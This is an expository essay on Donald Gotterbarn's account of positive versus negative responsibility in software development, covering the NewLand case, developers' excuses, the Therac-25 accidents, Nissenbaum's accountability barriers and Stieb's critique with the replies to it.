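# Donald Gotterbarn on positive and negative responsibility in computing

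## How software developers avoid responsibility, according to Gotterbarn

Negative responsibility is about blame. When something goes wrong, people look for the party at fault, and everyone involved looks for a reason why it is not them. Positive responsibility is the obligation to take into account the consequences of one's work for others. The moral philosopher John Ladd drew this distinction in the 1980s, in a chapter about computers. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn used it in 2001 to explain why software developers so often deny responsibility for what their systems do.

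Gotterbarn earned a doctorate in philosophy in 1971 and later taught computing at East Tennessee State University, where he is now professor emeritus. Much of his work has been on codes of ethics for the profession, and he co-wrote the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice. In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, honoured him for 25 years as chief architect of its code, according to East Tennessee State University's *Gotterbarn receives ACM award* (2018).

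Gotterbarn makes this argument in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (2001), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. He had written an earlier version for Bynum and Rogerson's textbook *Computer Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2003), which was still in press when the article appeared. The anthology *Computer Ethics* (2017) reprinted the article.

Gotterbarn opens with examples of computing failures. In the summer of 1991, a large part of the American telephone system went down after someone changed three lines in a signalling program of several million lines. Nobody had tested the change because it looked insignificant. In New Jersey, a man under house arrest took off his electronic anklet. One computer detected the tampering and called a second computer to report it, but got a busy signal and never called back. The man committed a murder while he was free. Gotterbarn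 asks how decent developers produce such results, and answers that computing has developed fast while its practitioners' idea of responsibility has hardly developed at all.

### Blame, liability and duty

People use the word "responsible" in a backward-looking sense when they ask who was at fault for an accident and who should be punished, and in a forward-looking sense when they ask what duties a person has. Merel Noorman describes both uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). A hospital pharmacist, for instance, is responsible in the forward-looking sense for checking doses throughout her career, and in the backward-looking sense only if a wrong dose gets past her.

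Liability is the legal form of backward-looking responsibility, and it determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty. Kari Gwen Coleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions for the fault that liability usually requires. The act must have caused the harm. The agent must have been at fault, by intentionally or negligently making harm inappropriately likely. The harm must also be of the sort the act made likely.

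These conditions don't fit software well. Coleman reports philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's observation that the programmer typically meets the fault condition, while the user meets the causal condition. Teams also make decisions jointly, and programmers reuse code that other people wrote for other purposes. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in late 2018 and early 2019. Investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training rather than to one culprit.

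Ladd thought that cases of this kind called for new concepts. In the PhilArchive abstract for his 1989 chapter, he writes that computer technology raises new sorts of ethical problems, and that philosophers cannot deal with them by applying ready-made categories. He called the traditional category "negative responsibility." Gotterbarn defines it as a search for whatever exempts a person from moral blame or legal liability. In *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, a paper on the claim that no human can fairly answer for some harms done by machines, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024) compare negative responsibility to a legal search for extenuating circumstances and add that people assign it after the fact.

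According to Gotterbarn, looking for someone to blame goes together with looking for a way to avoid responsibility, because once one person carries the blame, nobody else needs to feel accountable. Ladd rejected this reasoning. In a passage that Coleman quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, and that responsibility is more commonly "indirect and remote" than direct.

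Bernard Williams used "negative responsibility" differently from Gotterbarn in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, to mean a person's responsibility for what she fails to prevent.

### Computing as a crossword puzzle

Gotterbarn argues that software developers avoid responsibility because they mistakenly believe that computing is ethically neutral and that being responsible means being legally at fault.

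Gotterbarn thinks the belief in neutrality begins at university. Teachers set exercises such as finding the least common multiple of a set of numbers, and students only have to solve the problem as stated. He compares this to doing a crossword. The puzzle may be absorbing, but the solution matters little, and the solver's only other duty is to dispose of the paper properly. Developers who keep this habit at work forget that a program is a service to its users.

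In one of his examples, a programmer had to write software to move a large X-ray device up and down a vertical pole above a table, stopping at various fixed positions. In testing, the device moved accurately to every position from the top of the pole down to the table top. After the hospital had installed it, a technician took an X-ray, told the patient to get off the table, and set the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard, and staff later found the patient crushed to death between the machine and the table. Gotterbarn argues that a programmer who had thought about the room as well as the pole might have required an extra confirmation before the device moved all the way down.

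In another example, a defence contractor agreed to build a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile launcher. The specification required it to destroy a certain type of attack helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97 per cent efficiency, and the launcher did better. But a software error occasionally made it overheat so badly that it fatally burned the person holding it. When the government refused to make the final payment, the company sued for it, arguing that it was not responsible for the deaths because the system fully met the specification.

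Gotterbarn calls both cases real but gives no source for either and does not report how the lawsuit ended, so they are best read as illustrations. The X-ray programmer made an oversight, and nobody decided that the patient was not his concern, whereas the contractor knew about the deaths and afterwards relied on the specification to get paid. Both treated the specification as the whole job, and a developer can do that without any theory about the neutrality of technology.

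Some survey evidence suggests that the attitude exists outside such stories. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020) reports a 2011 study by Szekely in which most of the IT professionals who responded thought they bore no responsibility for the legality of the systems they helped to develop or run, and assigned it to management or the client. This supports Gotterbarn's description of what practitioners believe, but it doesn't test his further claim that the belief leads to disasters. Legality is also narrower than safety or usefulness, since a developer might reasonably leave the law to the company's lawyers and still care whether the system is safe.

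Ladd had already argued that computing is not neutral, because computers have created new ways to help people and to abuse them. According to Coleman's entry, Ladd thought people miss this because a computer system that works well is easy to overlook, and people do not examine the effects of something they have stopped noticing.

### The malpractice model and the NewLand case

The other mistaken belief is what Gotterbarn calls the malpractice model. People who hold it think of responsibility as legal blame and look for the right party to sue. They usually find the event that came immediately before the harm and helped cause it, then blame whoever brought that event about.

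Gotterbarn illustrates the consequences with an invented case in which nobody dies. The government of NewLand wastes a good deal of taxpayers' money administering a cumbersome accounting system. Jim, a local manager, knows where the waste is, though he does not understand the day-to-day procedures. He designs changes to cut costs and persuades his superiors to adopt them. Fred, a consultant with a good record in NewLand, wins the contract for the first stage. He meets Jim, studies the inputs and outputs the new system will need, and asks Joanne, one of his best engineers, to design the screens. She studies the required inputs and builds an interface. Jim is satisfied, and the system passes its acceptance test, meeting every stated requirement.

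Then the clerks start using it, and they find it so awkward that their complaints reach upper management, which drops the project and brings back the old system. The taxpayers keep paying for the waste. Fred's company gets few more contracts from NewLand, and there is now little chance that anyone will reform the accounts.

To assign responsibility, the malpractice model traces the clerks' dissatisfaction back one step to its immediate cause. That cause was Joanne's screens, so Joanne is to blame, and if the blame is severe and public enough, Fred and Jim will feel excused. Joanne does not want to take the blame alone, so she points out that Fred never properly understood the task, and that Jim, who knew he lacked the details, should have brought the clerks into the development. They can answer that she should have shown the clerks some preliminary screens. All of these criticisms are fair,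 but they spread the blame over three people, none of whom was the sole cause. Each can then say that their own share is negligible or impossible to pin down, so nobody is responsible.

Gotterbarn calls this diffusion of responsibility, and he rightly finds it paradoxical. The argument's premise is that several people failed in their obligations, and its conclusion is that none of them is therefore answerable. That would follow only if responsibility had to belong to one person or to no one. Courts do not assume this and can hold several defendants liable for one injury. The malpractice model describes what developers believe about blame, and it simplifies the law. Diffusion also affects how people work before anything goes wrong. Gotterbarn argues that if nobody in a large project will have to answer for a contribution, nobody has a prior commitment to do a competent job or to worry about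 the quality of the whole.

The case also illustrates what Ladd called "task responsibility", the idea that a person answers only for one narrowly defined task. The new screens had a field for every piece of data, but the fields came in a different order from the paper forms on the clerks' desks, so a clerk had to go back and forth between several screens to enter one form. Looking at the form would have prevented this. Joanne could reply that getting hold of the forms was not her job, and that if "they" wanted the screens to match, "someone" should have given her samples. This position is more comfortable for her than diffusion, because it lets her say that she did everything she had to do instead of admitting a share of the failure, however small.

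### The other excuses, and when they are sound

Gotterbarn also describes excuses that developers have used since the early days of computing. Some rely on word choice. Programmers talk about finding "bugs" in a program rather than mistakes they put there, and they concentrate on removing a bug rather than on how it got in. The term "computer error" also leaves out the programmer. If these excuses fail, developers can complain that the client did not specify what was "really" needed. If the specification was precise, they can cite the maxim that nobody can prove a program free of error. As a last resort, they can argue that complex systems are bound to fail sometimes, so a failure need not be anyone's fault.

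To these he adds a list of seven, drawn mostly from other writers on engineering and computer ethics:

- the developer had no direct and immediate causal link to the harm;
- acting responsibly would have conflicted with her own interests;
- she worked in a team or a large organisation and could not have done otherwise;
- she lacked the strength of will to do what she thought right;
- the computer was to blame;
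- science is ethically neutral;
- she suffered from "microscopic vision", a close focus on the details of a job that leaves its surroundings out of view.

Gotterbarn attributes all these excuses to the habit of tying responsibility to blame, without assessing them individually. That is too hasty for some of them. According to Noorman's entry, most accounts of moral responsibility require that the person had some causal influence on the outcome, was able to know and consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose. An excuse that truthfully shows one of these conditions was not met is a good excuse, at least against blame.

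Sound excuses are easiest to find among claims of ignorance. Noorman retells the story of a programmer who released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself, onto the early internet. It replicated much faster than he had expected and got out of control. Worms were so new then that it is debatable whether he was negligent. A programmer who did the same today would not have that defence. The complaint about the client is likewise sound if the client held back something that the developer could not have discovered by asking, but Joanne could have asked for the form. "Microscopic vision" explains why a competent person did not ask, but it excuses her only if she could not reasonably have been expected to consider more than her immediate task.

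The maxim about unprovable programs is weaker than it sounds, because engineers have proved that particular programs meet their specifications. Such a proof doesn't help when the specification is the problem, as it was in NewLand. Errors still survive in most large programs after careful work, so a developer who tested properly and missed an obscure one has a fair excuse, unlike the telephone engineers who skipped the test.

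Whether complexity excuses a developer depends on what she wants excused. The excuse relies on the idea of a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the kind of failure to expect from complex technology. Ladd, in an essay on the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, accepted that Bhopal was a typical normal accident, and took this as a reason for philosophers to think harder about responsibility. A particular combination of faults may well be impossible to foresee, and then it would be unfair to blame the designer for not foreseeing it. But she knew before she started that complex systems fail in some way or other, so she can still be at fault for leaving out safeguards. And many failures that people blame on complexity are simple, such as that of the X-ray device, which needed one more confirmation step.

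Causal distance excuses a developer only if her work played no part in the failure, and a software developer's work usually plays a real but remote part. A developer can also sometimes rightly say that she could not have done otherwise. An engineer who reported a fault, and whose managers shipped the product anyway, can say this with much more justification than one who kept quiet because everybody else did. Self-interest comes close to an excuse only when the threat to the developer amounts to coercion. Weakness of will is hardly an excuse at all, because a developer who pleads it admits that she knew what was right.

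According to Coleman's entry, people are tempted to blame the computer because it is often the nearest cause of the harm, they readily attribute intentions to it, and it does work for which a person used to be responsible. Ladd thought it "anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to a system. "The computer failed" can be true, for example when a component breaks, but someone still chose the component or decided to rely on it.

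Much of this catalogue overlaps with one that Nissenbaum published in 1996. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) restates her four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and "ownership without liability". The last means that software companies own and sell their products while disclaiming responsibility for them, often in terms of service that the customer must accept. Gotterbarn's two errors do not explain this barrier very well. A company may understand its legal risk and want the customer to bear it, without believing that software is ethically neutral or being confused about what responsibility is.

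## What positive responsibility requires

Gotterbarn describes positive responsibility as "the virtue of having or being obliged to have regard for the consequences" of one's actions for others, which covers both a character trait and a duty. Most of the rest of his discussion concerns the duty, and therefore what developers ought to do for the people their work will affect.

Gotterbarn complains that most professional codes don't distinguish between employers, clients and users. In the NewLand case, Joanne had different obligations to Fred as her employer, Jim as the client and the clerks as users, and those obligations could conflict. For example, Jim was content with screens that the clerks found unusable.

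### The verdict on NewLand

Several people can bear positive responsibility for the same failure, in different degrees. Joanne is responsible for not showing the clerks early screens, and Fred is responsible for not meeting them to find out what kind of interface they needed. Gotterbarn thinks Fred bears more of the responsibility, because he knew that Jim had only a limited knowledge of the system. Fred had also credited the quality of some of his earlier systems to his good relationship with their users, so he knew from experience how useful meeting the clerks could be. Gotterbarn includes this fact in his description of the case but doesn't use it as a reason.

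Positive responsibility does not require a person to be the direct or immediate cause of a failure. Fred designed none of the screens, so he would not be responsible under the malpractice model. To hold someone responsible for a past failure, Gotterbarn still requires some causal contribution, however remote, and Fred's neglect of the clerks was one. The responsibility to prevent similar failures in future requires no such contribution, so it falls on Fred and also on other practitioners who learn what happened in NewLand, even though they had nothing to do with it. Gotterbarn also thinks the profession as a whole acquires a responsibility, and he uses this to justify its work on standards of practice.

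For Gotterbarn, looking back means identifying the obligations that people failed to meet and learning from those failures. This makes positive responsibility closer to blame than the two labels suggest. He is willing to hold Joanne accountable for her failings, and he gives Fred a larger share of the responsibility because of what Fred knew, which is the sort of fact people cite when they blame someone. Anyone who says that Fred had a duty to meet the clerks, knew why it mattered and had no good excuse for not doing it has very nearly blamed him. The real difference is that Gotterbarn rejects the idea that blaming one person clears everyone else, and the habit of ending the inquiry once somebody has taken the blame.

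Gotterbarn's most demanding conclusion is that the computing professional has an obligation to meet upper management and convince them to reinstate the new accounting system, because she has obligations to the taxpayers as well as to the client and the users. Nobody hired Fred or Joanne to do this, and management might discount their advice because Fred's company would profit from resuming the project. They can owe at most an honest attempt to persuade management, and the attempt would make sense only if they first repaired the screens, because the clerks had been right to complain.

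### Four ethical theories and one duty

Gotterbarn claims that people can accept positive responsibility whatever ethical theory they hold. Citing Kenneth Laudon, who writes on information systems, he sorts theories by whether actions are judged by rules or by consequences, and by whether the theory starts from the individual or the group. He says each of the four combinations can support positive responsibility.

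| | Rules | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Collective** | Rules that follow from "the logic of the situation" | The greatest good for the greatest number (John Stuart Mill) |
| **Individual** | Universal duties that apply to everyone | Individuals advance social welfare by doing good acts (Adam Smith) |

He doesn't work through any of them, but we can test them on NewLand. All four theories can support the claim that somebody should have shown the clerks the screens, since this would have taken an afternoon and might have saved the project. They differ more when the duty is expensive to meet. Suppose the awkward screens had made each clerk's day a little worse but saved the taxpayers a fortune. A follower of Mill would add up the gains and losses and might well keep the screens. W. D. Ross, whom Gotterbarn cites for the universal duties, thought people have several basic duties, such as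 keeping promises and not harming others, and must weigh them against each other case by case. A follower of Ross would ask what Fred had promised and to whom, and could reach a different answer on the same facts.

Smith is an odd choice because his best-known argument is that people often serve the public unintentionally by pursuing their own interests. Self-interest gives Fred a reason to keep the clerks happy, since he loses contracts when they complain, but no reason to think about the taxpayers. In Gotterbarn's version, individuals do good in order to benefit society, which assumes the concern for others that the theory was supposed to justify.

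Collective rules are the hardest to assess because Gotterbarn says so little about them. If he means the rules that a group adopts for itself, what they require depends on the group. If the industry's rules had required only compliance with the specification, the missile contractor would have had a good defence.

Gotterbarn moves from saying that "most" ethical theories can justify positive responsibility to saying that any can. The weaker claim is safer, and it is enough to answer a developer who believes that computing has nothing to do with ethics, because nearly every theory gives the clerks' interests some weight. But Joanne can't use it to decide what to do when those interests conflict with the taxpayers'.

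### From practitioner to professional

Positive responsibility has a technical and a moral part. The technical part is to follow the field's good standards and procedures, which Gotterbarn finds in software development models and model university curricula. He regards these standards as minimal, and even the malpractice model requires following them. The moral part comes from values. Members of a profession pledge to use their skills for the good of society instead of doing whatever a client asks. Gotterbarn thinks technical skill alone cannot distinguish a professional from a technician.

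To become a computing professional, he adds, a practitioner must also commit to a "higher degree of care" for those affected by the product. He contrasts this with the standard of due care found in most occupations. A plumber, for example, must make sure that his work doesn't injure his customers or anyone else who uses the plumbing, but he has no responsibility to advise a customer that a new system might be bad for her business, her quality of life or the environment. A computing professional does have such responsibilities, and should care about maximising the good effects of a system as well as avoiding direct harm.

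This is a little unfair to plumbers, since one who knew that a new pump would be too loud for the customer's restaurant ought to mention it. A better reason to ask more of software developers might be that their customers can find out much less for themselves. People can hear a pump in a showroom, but the NewLand clerks could not judge the accounting system until it was on their desks.

Gotterbarn instead ties the higher duty to the professional's own commitment. But if the duty to consult the clerks came only from a pledge, Joanne could excuse herself from it by not pledging. His text can be read either way on this point. He first presents Fred's duty to meet the clerks as an example of positive responsibility in general, but later says that the computing professional had to make sure the system met the users' needs. The more sensible reading is that every practitioner owes the clerks a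 usable system, and that the pledge adds further duties, such as going back to management on the taxpayers' behalf. Even then, it is unclear how binding the further duties are. Gotterbarn calls the visit to management an obligation, but he also says that professional responsibility includes what is "ethically commendable", a term people usually use for acts that go beyond duty.

Gotterbarn looks to professional codes for the details. In 1998 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice, which he co-wrote. He says it attempts to define this sense of professional responsibility for software engineers. He also says it gives practitioners techniques for deciding between conflicting obligations, help that Joanne could not get from the four theories. *Science and Engineering Ethics* reprinted the code directly after his article.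 Such a code is also useful after a failure, because people can compare what a developer did with the standards her profession had already set.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Gotterbarn's hardest test for positive responsibility is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The overdoses contributed to three deaths, according to Noorman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

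The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam some 100 times stronger, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired the strong beam with the filter out of position, the patient received far too much radiation. Makers of such machines had traditionally fitted hardware interlocks, which stop the beam if the equipment is in the wrong place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks. Its previous model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors but hurt nobody because it still had the interlocks.

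One person wrote the software over several years, reusing code from an older machine and leaving very little documentation. AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, but did not justify the number. The operators' manual did not explain error messages such as "malfunction" followed by a number. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could proceed after many of them by pressing a key. One operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

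The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single dose was about 200 rads. When he asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, its engineers said it could not. After the next overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but the company changed the switch mechanism and claimed the system was now at least 100,000 times safer.

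In February 1986 AECL wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose there was impossible and that no similar incidents had occurred. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had sued. It gave similar assurances in March after an overdose in Tyler, Texas. The Tyler clinic found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later it overdosed another patient.

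Gotterbarn says Leveson concluded that, because many people were involved, nobody could assign responsibility for these events. He thinks she relied on a limited, negative concept of responsibility, and he objects to her calling the deaths "accidents". In his view, the developers are still responsible even if no single person is to blame.

This reading of the article is unfair. Leveson and Turner's closing lessons list management failures, including having no procedure for following up reported incidents, as well as overconfidence in the software, poor engineering practices and unrealistic risk assessments. They say they want to help others learn, not to criticise AECL or anyone else, and they warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake, but neither statement implies that nobody was responsible. They use "accident" as safety engineers do, to mean an unintended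 harmful event, including one that better work would have prevented. Noorman attributes to them the weaker conclusion that it is hard to blame a single person. That is much closer to the article, although the article's argument is mainly about causes.

Leveson and Turner sound rather like Gotterbarn on responsibility. They worry that strict standards could transfer responsibility from manufacturers to the government, and that some companies will consider their legal and moral responsibilities fulfilled once they have followed the standards. The missile contractor took the same attitude to his specification. Leveson and Turner also reject blaming everything on a software error, because AECL had fixed individual errors without making the machine safe.

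Gotterbarn could make a better complaint, that a list of contributing factors doesn't show who ought to have done what. His treatment of Fred suggests how to go further. If knowledge increases a person's share of responsibility, the people at AECL who knew of earlier injuries and let the company assure clinics that there had been none bear a great deal of it. The programmer is harder to judge because Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about his background. The operators bear much less responsibility because they had good reason to trust the machine.

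### Nissenbaum's case for accountability

Gotterbarn quotes Nissenbaum's 1994 article "Computing and Accountability" against Leveson. Nissenbaum warns that people who stop pursuing "blame and responsibility" in complex cases are accepting "agentless mishaps and a general erosion of accountability". Gotterbarn treats her as an ally, but in that sentence she defends the pursuit of blame.

Nissenbaum argued that computerised societies were systematically losing accountability because of the four barriers described earlier. By accountability she meant that one or more people would answer for a malfunction. The Ethics Unwrapped teaching case *Therac-25* (2022) applies her argument to the machine, on the ground that a community expects people to stand behind the quality of their work. According to Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nissenbaum included failures in which people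 lose only time, convenience or contentment, so the NewLand clerks would also be entitled to an answer.

Coleman's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several of her remedies. She wanted guidelines for producing safer systems. She also wanted to keep accountability distinct from the liability to compensate, which brings her close to Gotterbarn. Finding someone to pay can let everyone else off, whereas accountability applies to all who contributed. But she also recommended presuming that a malfunction is somebody's fault until careful consideration shows otherwise. Ladd, too, wanted people to assume that someone is responsible, however hard it is to tell who.

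Nissenbaum kept fault in her account of accountability, and there is little sign that she wanted less liability. One of the barriers to accountability she identified, ownership without liability, is that software companies have too little of it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, describe the 1996 version of her argument as framed in terms of moral blame. Noorman adds that accountability, as Nissenbaum understood it, can be a starting point for just punishment. Nissenbaum wanted people to ask both who should answer for a failure and who should pay for it, but as separate questions.

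Compensation is the clearest of those reasons. The Marietta patient lost her breast and the use of her arm, and lived in constant pain. Better engineering at AECL would protect later patients but do nothing for her, and somebody had to decide who owed her what. Positive responsibility, as Gotterbarn describes it, gives Fred a duty to prevent further failures but leaves open whether he owes anything to the people already harmed.

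Nissenbaum also expected accountability to improve practice, because people who must answer for harm have a strong incentive to prevent it. AECL's conduct gives this some support. In November 1985 Canadian regulators asked the company to install an independent interlock on the turntable, and the following January a lawyer for the Hamilton clinic asked for an independent check on the turntable's position. AECL did neither at the time. It drew up a full plan of corrections after the US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective in May 1986, and the agency and the users kept pressing the company until the plan's fifth version. The Marietta lawsuit was less effective, since AECL did not investigate the injury when the patient sued. Noorman notes that the prospect of punishment may also encourage a company to look for ways to shift the blame.

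Victims also have a claim to know what happened to them. The Marietta patient accused the technician of burning her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Neither the hospital nor her doctors could give her a satisfactory explanation. Leveson and Turner say that companies' fear of liability makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to find out, yet they took much of their evidence from lawsuits. That evidence included sworn testimony by AECL's quality assurance manager about how little the company had tested the software separately from the machine. In one of those suits the lawyers also tried to question the programmer, but the parties settled first.

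## Stieb's critique and the replies to it

In 2008 James Stieb, a philosopher at Drexel University, attacked positive responsibility in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The same issue carried short replies by Gotterbarn, the computer scientist Keith Miller and the psychologist Chuck Huff, and Stieb answered them the following year.

In *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, Stieb (2008) set out to defend programmers against the claims that they should answer for an "undisclosed list" of undesirable events connected with their work, and that a true understanding of responsibility would prevent most, if not all, computer disasters. He called these ideals "vague, counterproductive, and impossible".

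### What a developer would have to answer for

The complaint about the list has some basis in Gotterbarn's text. He uses words like "undesirable" for anything from a death to the clerks' annoyance in NewLand, and never says what falls outside the category. A developer cannot learn from him in advance what she will have to answer for, and it seems unfair to criticise her later for something nobody had told her to prevent.

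Gotterbarn (2008), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, denied that he held the view Stieb was attacking. He could at least point to the Software Engineering Code for a list of undesirable events. One of its 80 clauses requires engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe, meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests, and does not diminish quality of life or privacy or harm the environment. This is more definite than "undesirable events", though "quality of life" is still broad. But no profession has a complete list. A doctor cannot list every way she might harm a patient, and people still expect her to take care. The open list is a problem only if developers must prevent everything on it, rather than take reasonable care over what they can foresee.

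In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noorman understands positive responsibility in this narrower way, as striving to minimise foreseeable undesirable events. Noorman cites Stieb and Miller on how far this duty extends when many people build a system and no single programmer can understand all of it, and asks whether mobile phone makers should have anticipated the use of phones in roadside bombs. Noorman also cites a 2019 article in which Martin argues that a company selling a system for use in a particular context takes on responsibility for its ethical implications there. On this view, a firm that sells risk-assessment software to courts is responsible for bias in the scores that judges use. This rule gives developers a workable limit, but it doesn't settle the phone case, because makers sell phones for use more or less anywhere.

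Bugs make the charge of impossibility more pressing. Miller (2008), in *Critiquing a Critique*, thought Stieb's criticism raised significant moral issues, including the right attitude to bugs. If positive responsibility required error-free software, hardly anyone who writes large programs could meet it. But developers can meet a duty to test in proportion to the harm an error might do, which would mean spending longer testing the software for an X-ray machine than a screensaver.

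### Social needs and self-interest

Stieb also objected that positive responsibility makes it mandatory to satisfy social needs, and equates ethics with a kind of altruism. People disagree about what society needs, and nobody has the authority to impose their own version. Gotterbarn's text gives this objection some support, because he tells a profession to regard service to society as its "primary function" and asks professionals to maximise the good effects of their systems. Taken literally, a duty to maximise sets no limit on how much work a programmer must do.

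In NewLand, the clerks needed usable screens and the taxpayers needed cheaper accounts. Upper management sided with the clerks, and it is not clear who had the right to overrule it. Ladd, who supplied the concept of positive responsibility, had his own doubts about professional rules. In the subtitle of an essay Stieb cites, Ladd describes the quest for a code of engineering ethics as "an intellectual and moral confusion".

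But Gotterbarn wants the professional to convince management, not impose a decision on it. Most of his examples also don't need a theory of social needs, since nobody disputes that an X-ray machine should not crush a patient. Stieb's objection is stronger when a developer refuses to build something that the client wants and the law allows, because the developer's view of the public good then limits what other people get.

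In a note, Stieb explains that by self-interest he means roughly what Aristotle called *eudaimonia*, "a full and active life according to reason and virtue", so he was not defending greed. This makes his position more attractive, but also closer to Gotterbarn's. Aristotle counted justice and generosity among the virtues, so a programmer who wanted to live well in his sense would already care whether her work hurt people. She would show the clerks her screens because good engineers do that, and would not think of it as a sacrifice. The two men can still disagree about why Joanne should consult the clerks. For Gotterbarn, they have a claim on her, whereas on an Aristotelian view of self-interest her reason starts from her own good life. In practice, the difference would matter mainly when consulting them meant giving up a great deal.

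Stieb's abstract also says that positive responsibility confuses efficient engineering with moral engineering. Joanne's screens were badly designed, and it is fair to ask what calling them irresponsible adds. Engineering can certainly be efficient without being moral, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes. Software in some of the company's diesel cars detected when regulators were inspecting them and kept pollution within the legal limits only then. Engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. The software worked as designed, and the excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

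Competent work can be immoral, but incompetent work can also be wrong, because a careless engineer wrongs the people who depend on her. Gotterbarn treats the technical and moral parts of responsibility separately, so the charge that he confuses them is too strong. NewLand illustrates the difference poorly, though, because better design would have solved nearly every problem in the case.

### Impossible ideals and moral ecology

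Huff's (2008) reply, *It is Not All Straw, But it Can Catch Fire*, is subtitled "In Defense of Impossible Ideals in Computing". He cites the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who held that an ideal nobody can fulfil may still show people where they fall short. Safety engineers work with ideals of this kind. An airline may not expect to avoid crashes for ever, but replacing its target of zero with one that allowed some crashes would hardly make it safer. An impossible ideal is much less suitable as a standard for blame, since everyone fails it. Stieb's worry is therefore reasonable wherever Gotterbarn moves from encouraging developers to holding them accountable.

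Huff also used the idea of a "moral ecology", meaning the values that surround people in their work. He uses the term in *In Praise of Moral Persuasion* to cover both the fairly stable values that members of a profession negotiate and the local ethical climates of particular workplaces, which vary widely. According to Stieb, Huff called the critique a "profitable misreading" that exhibited the moral ecology of organisations "dedicated narrowly to financial success". Huff thought one could show that ecologies driven by customers or by quality were more important.

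Some evidence supports preferring them in at least one respect. A teaching text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong cites a study known as the Hitachi report, according to which communication between managers and engineers breaks down predictably in finance-driven companies.

In his 2009 rejoinder, Stieb acknowledged that Gotterbarn had explicitly rejected the "hyper-inflated" reading of positive responsibility, but argued that the reading persisted. He also denied that it belonged to any single moral ecology, or that anyone could show that one ecology was more important than the others.

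The acknowledgement matters because refuting an exaggerated version of a view does not refute the moderate version. Stieb is right that an overall ranking of moral ecologies would require people to agree on their values first, but a narrower comparison would not. If finance-driven companies tend to block engineers' warnings, a company that wants those warnings to reach decision-makers has a good reason to organise itself differently.

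### Would the disasters have happened anyway?

The other claim Stieb criticizes, about preventing disasters, is quite close to what Gotterbarn wrote. Near the end of the 2001 article, Gotterbarn says that the four disasters it opens with, including the Therac-25, clearly "would not have occurred" if practitioners had understood and adopted positive professional responsibility. He doesn't say this of "most if not all" disasters, and in the abstract he says only that the idea will "reduce many problems". But he offers no evidence for the stronger claim beyond the four cases themselves.

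The 1991 telephone outage supports Stieb fairly well. Anyone who changes a live signalling program can foresee that the change might break it, and testing was the obvious precaution. Skipping the test because the change was so small was a misjudgement of risk, which even developers who care a great deal about callers can make. A company rule that every change must pass a test would have worked whether or not the engineers cared, provided the test covered the part that failed.

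The software failure in the electronic anklet case was easy to foresee, because telephone lines are often busy and the first computer's report was useless unless it got through. A designer who thought about the public would probably have asked what happens when the call fails and made the computer dial again. Redialing might not have prevented the murder, because somebody would still have had to read the alert and find the man in time.

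The remaining case is the least convincing. French police shot innocent people after receiving an erroneous computer report, and Gotterbarn gives the incident a single sentence. The mistake could have come from the program, a typing error or an outdated record. Developers can always foresee that some records will be wrong, so they could have made the system display the age and source of each report. Even so, programmers' attitudes do not control the police's decision to shoot.

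Gotterbarn's claim also depends on what he means by adopting positive responsibility. If it includes taking every precaution that later proves necessary, the claim is true by definition. If it means caring about the people affected and taking reasonable precautions, the claim is a prediction, which is plausible for the telephone network and the anklet's missed call but doubtful for the murder and the shootings. He would have done better to stay with "reduce many problems".

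### The Software Development Impact Statement

The Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS) is a more practical answer to Stieb's complaint that positive responsibility is difficult to apply. Gotterbarn and his colleague Simon Rogerson had developed this procedure, modelling it on the environmental impact statements that developers prepare before a building project. *Reducing Software Failures* (Gotterbarn 2002) presents it as a way to find harms that ordinary project planning misses, since planners usually look for delays, extra costs and unmet specifications.

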